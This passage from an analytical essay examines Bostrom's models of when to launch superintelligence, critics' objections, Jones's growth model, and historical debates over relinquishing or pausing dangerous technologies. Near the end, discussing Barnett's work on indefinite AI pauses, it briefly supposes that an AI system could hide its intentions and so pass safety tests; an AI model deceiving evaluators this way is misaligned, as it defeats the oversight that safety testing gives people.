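Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong asked who would get the extra years, and one suggested that only billionaires might. If 3,000 people lived for 1,400 years and everyone else gained nothing, average life expectancy would rise by only about four hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. If a tenth of humanity benefited, the highest risk worth taking would be 77 per cent. The model therefore relies on wide access, which nobody can guarantee, although Bostrom had made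 it a condition of the transhumanist project.

Another reader objected that AI could lead to something worse than death, because a few powerful people might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. This could change the result a good deal. If failure meant 1,400 years of a life as bad as the successful outcome is good, launching would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were below about 49 per cent.

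A third reader offered a different deal, in which someone kills 97 per cent of people so that the remaining 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be the same as if everyone took a 97 per cent risk of extinction. Almost everyone would find this deal monstrous, even though it is better in one respect, since the survivors could rebuild and have children.

Bostrom replied that he had never meant to show that a 97 per cent risk was acceptable. The model shows only that, under its assumptions, life expectancy would rise at risks up to that level, and it leaves out fairness and people's dislike of gambling with their lives. He also said that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting technology progress, and that the lottery leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they also show that a rise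 in average life expectancy doesn't determine whether a gamble is acceptable.

### How long to wait

In practice there is a third option, which is to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom's second model weighs the people who die during the wait against the fall in risk. It uses four quantities:

- **m₀** is the annual death rate before launch, which he set at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent.
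- **m₁** is the annual death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- **p₀** is the probability that launching today would kill everyone.
- **r** is the rate at which safety research reduces that probability. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

After t years the risk is p₀e<sup>−rt</sup>, and a fraction e<sup>−m₀t</sup> of the people alive today are still living. Their expected years of life are therefore

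E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m₀t</sup>) ÷ m₀ + e<sup>−m₀t</sup> × (1 − p₀e<sup>−rt</sup>) ÷ m₁

The first part counts the years people live while waiting, and the second counts the years they can expect after the launch. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the best time to launch:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. Otherwise, the best time is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). After that, the ordinary deaths during another year of waiting outweigh the reduction in risk. When risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the threshold is 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304, or about 19 per cent.

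1. **The starting risk is 50 per cent.** The best wait is ln(0.50 ÷ 0.186) ÷ 0.105, or about 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Expected remaining life is about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch, although a fifth of the people now alive die during the wait.
2. **The starting risk is 10 per cent.** This is already below the threshold, so the best choice is to launch immediately.

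The results for other starting risks and rates of progress are:

| Fall in risk each year | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

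*Best time to launch in Bostrom's basic timing model. He printed 14.3 years for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year; a LessWrong reader recalculated it as 31.4.*

Long waits are best only when the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves very fast, the wait can be short, and if it hardly improves at all, waiting achieves little. The most surprising result is in the top row, where someone who believes that nothing can reduce a 95 per cent risk should launch at once, because in the first model a 5 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years and the alternative is worth 40.

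The assumed death rate of 2.5 per cent a year makes waiting look more harmful than it is. At that rate, about 200 million people would die each year, more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. An average of forty remaining years doesn't mean that one person in forty dies this year, because most people are young and their deaths are decades away. The actual rate is about 0.75 per cent, and using it in the formula lowers the threshold from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. Someone facing a 10 per cent risk should then wait roughly five years instead of launching immediately, and someone facing a 50 per cent risk should wait considerably longer than 9.4 years.

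Bostrom advised LessWrong readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The correction doesn't change the direction of the argument, since existing people would still lose a great deal from decades of waiting. But it weakens the case for launching immediately when the risk is around 10 or 15 per cent.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

The basic model values a year of life in the thirtieth century as highly as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom added a discount rate, ρ, of 3 per cent a year. Discounting makes the centuries after a successful launch less valuable but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. The threshold becomes (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + ρ + r), which is about 15 per cent when risk falls by 10 per cent a year, so the wait is longer.

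He next supposed that life after the launch would be better as well as longer. Under that assumption, a person who discounts the future cares less about living for centuries but is also more eager for the better life to begin. If the improvement is large enough, this impatience becomes a reason to launch sooner.

Finally, Bostrom allowed for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He modelled this by making each extra year add less value than the one before, using a standard formula from health economics in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. A life twice as long is then worth only about 1.67 times as much, so the coin toss is a bad bet.

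| Assumptions | 20% starting risk | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Same, with life twice as good after launch | Now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Same, with life ten times as good | Now | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |
| Discounting, life twice as good, and risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

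*Best wait when safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year.*

These changes are modest when safety research makes good progress, but much larger when progress is slow. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, an immediate launch is optimal in the basic model, but a 3 per cent discount rate raises the optimal wait to 29 years and a 5 per cent rate raises it to 56. If the risk doesn't fall at all, a 3 per cent rate changes the optimal choice from launching immediately to never launching.

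The quality of the future also has a limited effect on how much risk is worth taking to reach it quickly, because a better utopia makes it more important not to ruin the chance of getting there. When risk falls by 10 per cent a year and the discount rate is 3 per cent, even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below about 34 per cent. Claims about how good posthuman life would be therefore aren't enough to settle how fast to go.

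These models also assume only moderate caution. Applied to the choice between now and never, the 0.74 formula lowers the limit from 97 to about 93 per cent. Bostrom took the formula from studies of how people value different lengths of life, but those studies concern ordinary human lifespans. It is a big leap to assume that someone who would make a certain trade between ten years and twenty would make a similar one between forty and 1,400.

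### A short pause at the end

In the models so far, anyone could launch superintelligence today, and safety research makes steady progress. Bostrom next divided the future into two phases. In the first, developers can't yet build the system, so safety researchers have to study weaker ones. In the second, the system is ready to launch, and researchers can test it directly, perhaps with its help. He expected safety to improve very quickly at the start of the second phase, then more slowly as researchers dealt with the easier problems.

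In one scenario, the system is ready in five years, and risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. If the risk today is 20 per cent, the best pause before launch is about nine months. For a risk of 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years, and for 95 per cent it is five years.

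Bostrom also considered letting people speed up the first phase, and summed up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a risk of 20 or 50 per cent, it would be best to have the system ready immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than otherwise.

The recommended pauses depend heavily on when Bostrom assumed that safety research would slow down. In most cases with a substantial risk, they last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is exactly when he assumed the slowdowns would happen. He also assumed that the first 1.3 years would cut the risk almost in half, so waiting that long is worthwhile. Nobody knows whether having the finished system would help safety research this much. If researchers needed several years to learn how to test it, the best pause would be longer, and there would be less reason to hurry to build the system.

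The best length for the pause also depends on ordinary death rates. Bostrom thought that AI systems just short of superintelligence might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons. If the death rate doubled, the best pause would generally be shorter, falling from 2.2 to 1.3 years in the five-year scenario with an 80 per cent starting risk.

He then considered what people should do if they don't know how dangerous the system is. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, and researchers run a new test each time their work has reduced it by another fifth. If the risk at that moment is 30 per cent, the system has a 30 per cent chance of failing the test. Developers should then launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance.

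Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it raised the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduced the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortened the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the risk rose from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. People were better off in both cases by the model's measure, because they spent less time waiting when the system was probably safe. Bostrom stressed that developers must be willing to change their plans in response to the results, since the benefit disappears if they ignore them.

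### Why the old and the young disagree

An average conceals large differences between people. Someone who wants only to live as long as possible should compare the risk of the launch with their own risk of dying soon. If h is their current annual death rate, they should prefer to wait until the launch risk falls below (h − m₁) ÷ (h + r). When risk falls by 10 per cent a year, this gives very different answers by age:

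- An eighty-year-old with a 5 per cent chance of dying in the coming year should accept a risk of up to about 32 per cent.
- A forty-year-old with a 0.25 per cent chance should accept less than 2 per cent.
- A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country should not accept any risk yet. Their death rate is already as low as Bostrom assumed superintelligence would make it, so they lose nothing by letting the launch become safer.

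Bostrom wrote that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not survive a long wait. Many philosophers and economists think that helping the worst off matters more than giving an equal benefit to people already doing well. Bostrom argued that this view would favour launching earlier than his other models suggest, although he didn't calculate by how much.

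The argument assumes that the old are among the worst off because they have the fewest years left, even though they have already lived the longest. Bostrom doubted that years already lived should count against someone. He imagined a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with a disease that will kill each of them at thirty, and only one dose of a drug that would let the recipient live to fifty. It seems wrong to say that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim to it. He preferred to compare people's total lifespans. In rich countries this also tends to favour the old, because today's children can expect to live longer thanks to decades of medical progress.

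Bostrom also considered the "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. This view would favour a much later launch, because the young could lose the lifespan that the old have already had, and the extra centuries would count for less. He rejected it because he thought people were confusing age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. If medicine restored the health of a seventy-year-old whose friends were still alive, he saw no reason why another year should be worth less to them. That is a fair reply to someone who fears frailty, but a weaker one to someone who thinks everyone should have seventy years before anyone takes risks to have a thousand.

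### Growth, longer life and Jones's planner

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) considered a similar choice in terms of income, asking when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. He imagined a planner who decides how long to run AI that makes people richer every year but carries a constant annual risk of extinction.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. An extra year of AI is worthwhile as long as 10 per cent more consumption is worth more than a 1 per cent chance of death. The planner should therefore stop when a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones started from a ratio of about six, which rises as people get richer because they have more to live for and less need of extra money.

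How quickly well-being rises with consumption depends on a number economists write as γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Years of running AI | Increase in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | About 55-fold | 33% |
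| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

A planner might therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or only a one-in-fifty chance, depending on how much people would value being richer. If γ is above 1, the value of wealth also has an upper limit. With γ at 2 and the same figures otherwise, even unlimited consumption would justify a one-off risk of only about 14 per cent, because people who can already buy most of what they need have a lot to lose.

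Longer life changes the result because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money. Extinction and medicine both affect how many years people live, so people can compare the two directly. If AI cut the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years. Someone who valued every year equally would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction in exchange, even if their income never changed. Jones found that the planner would tolerate a much higher total risk once AI also reduced mortality.

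Jones's model therefore supports Bostrom's focus on lifespan. Greater wealth justifies very little risk unless people value it unusually highly, and most of the person-affecting case for speed depends on whether the technology would stop people ageing and dying.

In Jones's first model, waiting has no benefit of its own, because the risk for each year of using AI is fixed. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extended the analysis to include growth without AI and safety improvements during a pause. According to an August 2025 update, the code had sometimes missed the best answer when calculating pauses. With the corrected code, pausing was best in some cases.

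### What Bostrom did and did not recommend

Bostrom claimed that for people alive today, developing superintelligence could raise life expectancy even if it carried a high risk of killing everyone. He also claimed that the best delay was usually modest, and that a pause of a given length would probably do the most good once the system was ready but not yet in general use. These claims concern only the interests of existing people, under stated assumptions. They don't imply that developers should launch as soon as they can, and in most of his later models some delay is best.

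He wrote that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and attempts to change it have other effects. He listed many ways a pause could go wrong, including by becoming permanent. He offered "swift to harbor, slow to berth" only as a possible practical lesson for readers who wanted one.

Some of his other wording was less guarded. He stated without qualification that the appropriate comparison is surgery, not Russian roulette. In the version on his website, he wrote that it "becomes clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the LessWrong version has "becomes plausible". The LessWrong wording is easier to defend, because the conclusion depends on how dangerous the system is, how fast safety improves and whether everyone gets the medicine.

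### Slowing ageing by other means

The comparison between forty years and 1,400 assumes that only superintelligence could extend life so much. Bostrom accepted that a cure for ageing from another source would change the result. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years to launch superintelligence. Most could expect to be alive to benefit, and their risk of dying during the wait would be similar to the risk they now face over less than ten years.

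The effect is large even with a less dramatic breakthrough. Suppose ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years, which means an annual death rate of 0.5 per cent. In Bostrom's basic model, with risk falling by 10 per cent a year, this changes the best choice for someone facing a 10 per cent risk from launching immediately to waiting about nine years.

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that Bostrom had modelled the speed of safety research in great detail but had never estimated how likely a breakthrough against ageing was. He had treated it as a side case, although by his own account it could considerably delay the best launch date. Another reader pointed to cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. This reader argued that if a small chance of living for centuries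 justifies risking everyone's life, it surely justifies paying for cryonics, which endangers nobody else.

Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a good reason to wait longer. He thought there was a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up, and he saw major social obstacles. Research on ageing had been slow so far. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which gave him another reason to prefer a late pause to an early one. He gave no probabilities, so it is hard to know how much of the apparent urgency would remain. Someone who thinks ageing has a good chance of being slowed within thirty years has much less reason to accept a high risk now, especially if they are young.

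### What people want besides their own years

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Bostrom had counted only quality-adjusted years of life, when people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. He wrote that the surgery comparison seemed to leave out the patient's own preferences. He also expected people to quote the paper as vague support for acceleration.

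Bostrom replied that a surgeon can analyse the risks of an operation and still leave the decision to the patient. He thought concern for relatives might roughly cancel out, since grandparents want their grandchildren to be safe and grandchildren want their grandparents to survive. AI could also make the world easier to understand by explaining it. But he accepted that the wish for humanity to continue belonged in a different analysis, which he had left for future work.

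This concession matters because the wish belongs to people alive now. A person-affecting view can count what they want for the future, including that humanity should outlive them. Bostrom's models leave out both the people who might live later and anything that existing people would sacrifice for them.

One LessWrong reader tried to measure how much concern for later generations would lengthen the wait. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the basic model gives a wait of eight months and a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If people would give up a tenth of that, leaving 1,008 years, to improve humanity's chance of survival, they would wait about eleven years, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19. The results in favour of haste are therefore fragile, since even a fairly small concern for later generations can add a decade to the wait.

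The mathematician Olle Häggström went further in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), calling the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom answer charges of recklessness by saying he was only working out what one moral view implied. Häggström thought Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that might never come. He also doubted that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to a thousand, and criticised Bostrom for not discussing consent. He feared that policymakers would take Bostrom's paper literally.

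Häggström was right that in some cases the best choice is to launch immediately despite a 95 per cent risk. In the basic model this happens only when safety research makes no progress, and with a 3 per cent discount rate it doesn't happen at all. His guess about public opinion is plausible, but he gave no survey evidence for it.

Bostrom had already answered a similar complaint on LessWrong. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to study the parts of a complicated moral question one at a time. He had spent much of his career on the impersonal part, so it would be hard to accuse him of hiding it.

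Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected that a view with no place for future generations was about as useful a guide to policy as a sociopath's outlook. He thought that applying it to earlier generations would have led them to gamble humanity's future on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom responded that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. For instance, they spend far more on current services than on preventing climate change, and they leave debts to their successors. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

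The surveys by Schubert and colleagues give some support to each of them. Most people found extinction uniquely bad only when it would destroy a utopia, and a failed launch would put such a utopia at risk.

By the same arithmetic, the best time to wait depends heavily on whose survival counts. Suppose the aim is for civilisation to survive, and the only danger in waiting is a 0.01 per cent annual chance of some other catastrophe. If the AI risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, and the years lost by waiting are negligible beside the length of the future, the best wait is about sixty years, by which time the risk is about 0.1 per cent. For people alive today, Bostrom's basic model gives a best wait of 9.4 years, with a risk of 19 per cent. Most of the people who would gain from a launch at that point would die during a sixty-year wait.

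## Whether a ban could work, and whether it would ever end

In his timing models, Bostrom treats the launch date as something people can choose. According to premise 4, abstaining from a technology would cause the loss, either by delaying the benefits or by shutting them out for ever. Whether that is true depends on how much choice people really have. If developers ignored a ban, it would cause no delay, and even an effective ban would not shut the benefits out for ever if it ended after ten years. Transhumanists complained both that bans would fail and that they would do enormous damage by succeeding, and it isn't obvious that both complaints can be right.

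### Joy's proposal

Bill Joy was a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had spent his career building new technology. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, nevertheless proposed relinquishing the most dangerous work in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He argued in four steps:

1. All three fields could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but an engineered germ or a microscopic machine could multiply out of control.
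2. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and large facilities. The new technologies would require little more than knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause mass destruction.
3. Defences would not arrive in time. A shield against runaway nanomachines might itself attack living things, and people who fled into space might take the danger with them.
4. The only realistic alternative left is to stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous, by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

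Joy agreed with the transhumanists that these technologies could cure diseases and extend life considerably, but he thought the dangers outweighed the benefits. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a self-described optimist who gave humanity only a better than even chance of surviving.

Joy's main evidence that relinquishment could work was the renunciation of biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally, and most countries later joined a 1972 convention against them. Joy explained that such weapons take great effort to create but are easy for others to copy, so Americans were safer not creating them. The example is less encouraging than he suggested, because the convention provides for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme.

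Medicines are also harder to give up than weapons. Joy conceded that the military and commercial uses of the new technologies aren't clearly separate, so inspectors would have to check ordinary laboratories and companies on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in person. He expected people to resist the loss of privacy. To make the checks bearable, he suggested new protections for trade secrets and an oath committing scientists to report violations. He considered the problem difficult but solvable. He didn't say who would decide which research was too dangerous, or when, if ever, it could resume.

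Joy also doubted that living almost for ever was the best thing to hope for. He borrowed from the French writer Jacques Attali a list of four utopias people have pursued: eternity, liberty, equality and fraternity. Joy was drawn to fraternity, in which people find their happiness in the happiness of others. Whether or not bans work, this part of his case challenges the transhumanists' belief that a society without their technology would miss the greatest goods.

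### More's reply

Max More answered a month later in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling", and put its chances of succeeding worldwide at practically zero. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised them health, wealth and military power, and that governments had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are frightening and relatively easy to detect.

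Max More argued that a partial ban would be worse than none, because responsible people would obey it and leave the most powerful tools to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster while working on defences.

The moral part of More's reply began with the people new medicine could save. Joy had worried about human extinction, and More wrote that he saw it happening every day, one person at a time. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that people excuse only because it is familiar. Unlike the extinction Joy feared, however, these deaths leave humanity in existence. The two could be similarly bad for people alive today, since either would eventually kill them all, but they are very different for anyone who also cares whether there are later generations.

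More then went further, writing that he found mere survival inadequate. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he wrote, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value the free search for knowledge and intellectual, emotional and spiritual progress. He didn't say how large an improvement he would turn down, and refusing one percentage point is very different from refusing thirty. His values clearly conflict with a lasting ban, but extinction would end the search for knowledge too, so someone who cares only about progress has a reason to accept a temporary ban that makes extinction less likely.

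More suspected that he and Joy disagreed about values as well as facts. The disagreement about values would matter to Joy's proposal only if a global ban had a chance. If it had none, as More claimed, the proposal failed even by Joy's standards, and nobody needed to decide how much survival matters compared with progress.

### Kurzweil's narrower version

Kurzweil first alerted Joy to the dangers, and he often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted relinquishment "at the right level", but argued that giving up all technology was neither possible nor desirable. He thought giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was nearly as unrealistic, because the field resulted from a general trend towards smaller components that countless separate projects were pursuing. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground,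 where terrorists might end up as the only experts.

He preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, which forbids particular designs. For example, the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, proposed that engineers should never build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Another example was to forbid self-copying machines from carrying their own instructions, so that they would have to fetch them from a secure central server, which could withhold them.

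These rules would keep most of the benefits, because a medical nanomachine doesn't need to replicate in the wild. But they do little about someone who wants to cause harm. More pointed out that careless or malicious developers would ignore even narrow limits. Kurzweil therefore added regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance. Like Joy's plan, his would reduce privacy, though he hoped it would do so less.

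Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up, estimating that the damage they did was worth less than 0.1 per cent of the benefits of computers and networks. He granted that these viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that people would respond far more vigorously to a deadly threat. That may be so, but programmers improved their defences by learning from thousands of attacks, and people might not get a second chance after an engineered plague.

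| | Joy | More | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fact:** could a broad ban hold everywhere? | Yes, with intrusive checks | Almost certainly not | No, the work would go underground |
| **Fact:** could defences keep up? | Not in time | Yes, if open societies move fast | Probably, with regulation and policing |
| **Value:** what matters most? | Survival, and a kinder society | Ending suffering and going beyond human limits | Relieving suffering while managing the danger |

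### The Proactionary Principle

More later turned his objections into a general rule for deciding about new technology. *The Proactionary Principle* drew on a 2004 Extropy Institute conference and offered the rule as a replacement for the precautionary principle, which by then was part of many environmental treaties.

The precautionary principle has several versions. In the strong one, which activists adopted at Wingspread in 1998, people should take precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if science hasn't fully established the cause. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to go ahead. The weaker version in the 1992 Rio Declaration covers only serious or irreversible damage, and says that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

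Max More objected that people who apply the precautionary principle imagine the worst about a new technology and assume that nothing bad will follow from refusing it. He argued that they overlook the technology's benefits and the harm that regulation can do by making people poorer, and that they treat natural dangers as more acceptable than artificial ones. He wrote that if earlier generations had followed such a rule, there would be no electricity, X-rays or chlorinated water. In The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly developed the same point, arguing that inaction also has unintended effects and that people should weigh its harms too.

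*The Proactionary Principle* (2005), More's revised text, moves the burden of proof to those who want restrictions. Under the principle, decision-makers should estimate what people would lose without the technology, treat natural and technological risks alike, and restrict only what has a significant probability of causing severe harm, in proportion to the danger.

More's criticism is convincing against the Wingspread version, because almost nobody can prove that an activity will do no harm. The Rio version already lets people weigh costs. More's own rule has the opposite weakness, because it puts "known and proven" threats before hypothetical ones, and immediate threats before distant ones. This works well for pesticides, where evidence builds up from many small harms, but a disaster that can happen only once remains hypothetical until it happens, and then nobody can use the evidence. The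 rule also gives more weight to irreversible harms, but he didn't explain how to balance this against the preference for proven ones.

Ageing and disease are proven threats, so the rule supports research on them. Posthuman joys are as hypothetical as runaway nanomachines, and anyone who applies the rule consistently would have to discount both.

The 2005 version also adds a clause that More called "Renew and Refresh", under which decision-makers should set a trigger for revisiting their decision once conditions may have changed. The principle would therefore permit a moratorium that is proportionate to a serious danger and has a review date, but not an open-ended ban.

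### Whether everything possible gets built

More and Kurzweil both thought that someone would build the technology whatever the critics did. Bostrom gave this idea a more careful form in his 2009 essay *The Future of Humanity*. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines the conjecture as the claim that people will eventually obtain all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease". Bostrom's essay limits the claim to important basic capabilities, so a pointless gadget that no one ever makes would not refute it.

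The conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might continue science in general but never agree to develop one particular technology. A permanent ban on a single technology would be a counterexample of the second kind, so anyone who accepts the conjecture must expect such a ban to fail eventually.

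"In the end" could mean ten years or ten thousand, so the conjecture addresses the fear that a technology will never be built, but not what delay would lose. If the conjecture is true, only a general halt to science and technology could permanently prevent that technology's development, an outcome Bostrom later classed under permanent stagnation. Someone who believes the conjecture should worry much less about a treaty on one technology than about the world giving up on research altogether, unless the treaty would lead to that.

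### Technologies that people held back

The conjecture's practical importance depends on how long people can resist a technology that would benefit them. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people often do resist such technologies. She listed technologies that seemed valuable but that people had slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, new recreational drugs, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate).

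In Grace's most striking example, American regulators prohibited human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also mentioned an unintended delay. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concluded that economic pressure to develop a useful technology is weaker than people assume.

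AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects further cases and tries to quantify them. It estimates the value of geoengineering at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, drew lessons from case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. The project counts a case as restraint only if the incentive was large and the worry that outweighed it concerned something other than imminent harm to the decision-makers themselves. These criteria matter because some of Grace's examples may show only that a technology wasn't worth having, a doubt she raised herself about chemical and biological weapons.

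These cases are strong evidence that people can slow a valuable technology, but weaker evidence that they can stop one for good. None of the modern examples has lasted more than a few generations. American regulators eventually allowed the strep A trials again, and several countries kept building nuclear power stations while others stopped.

The same cases also support premise 4. If people can hold back a vaccine for thirty years, restraint can lead to many deaths. The disease killed 500,000 people a year, or about 15 million over that period, though nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved. Grace's history suggests that bans are more feasible, and therefore more dangerous, than More believed.

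### Restraint without a world government

Much coordination happens without a treaty, though Grace thought people dismiss coordination because they imagine one that every country signs and is constantly tempted to break. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody would gain by it. Even people who find Victorian dress more beautiful than modern clothes rarely wear it in the street, because others would find it odd. Countries with very different cultures have avoided human cloning without first agreeing to. If a technology were clearly dangerous to whoever built it, good information might be enough to stop most people from building it, and stigma might discourage many of the rest.

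She used simple games to show when this could work. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs a side 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. Building is then always the better choice. Grace next supposed that any building at all carries a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything, which costs each side 10. The average results for one side are:

| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
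|---|---|---|
| **It builds** | −6 | −1 |
| **It holds back** | −10 | 0 |

Each side now does best by copying the other. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start, but if one builds, the other should too. With these payoffs, this is true when the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 per cent. Below that range, a side should build whatever the other does, and above it, neither should build.

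Grace stressed that she had made up the numbers, and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the price of a research programme. Suppose the loss is 100 instead of 10. A side that expects the other to hold back should then also hold back whenever the chance of disaster is above about 8 per cent. But the 90 per cent figure stays the same, because once the other side is building, both already face the disaster, and in this model a second builder adds nothing to the danger. A very valuable future therefore makes mutual restraint easier to maintain, but doesn't help restore it once one side has started building.

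This supports part of what both More and Grace believed. Restraint can be stable without a world government if each side is confident that the others are holding back, but without that confidence, even people who dread the technology have a reason to build it.

### Barnett on pauses that last

A ban that didn't collapse might last too long. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) distinguished moratoriums that were lifted quickly from those that became indefinite bans. The first group includes the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974 and the 2014 moratorium on making viruses more dangerous in the laboratory. In the second group, the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to the 1963 treaty, and bans on human cloning and on editing inheritable genes show no sign of ending.

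Half a dozen cases can show that both things happen, but not how often. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty also left countries free to test underground, and they went on developing nuclear weapons for decades. The ban has lasted, but it covers only some kinds of test, and the people who wanted the weapons gave up rather little.

Barnett put the chance of an indefinite AI pause at between 10 and 50 per cent. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with no regulation, and that have no fixed or predictable end date, "without necessarily lasting forever". By advanced AI he meant systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. He discussed a permanent ban separately and did not find it particularly plausible.

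He described three ways in which such restrictions could come about:

- **Governments could ban the technology openly**, as many have banned human cloning.
- **They could extend a temporary halt.** After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out.
- **They could regulate so strictly that hardly anyone builds.** It is legal to build nuclear power stations in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

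Politics from before the accident explain much of the German case. An earlier government had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, so a movement was ready to make the halt permanent. A temporary halt without such a movement might be easier to lift.

Barnett thought that a pause in AI would tend to continue by default. If governments required proof that a system was safe, developers might be unable to provide it for decades, because a system that hid its intentions could pass the tests. Computers would also keep improving during the pause, so lifting it would allow a sudden leap in what developers could build. Because a longer pause would make that leap larger and more frightening, governments might keep extending the pause.

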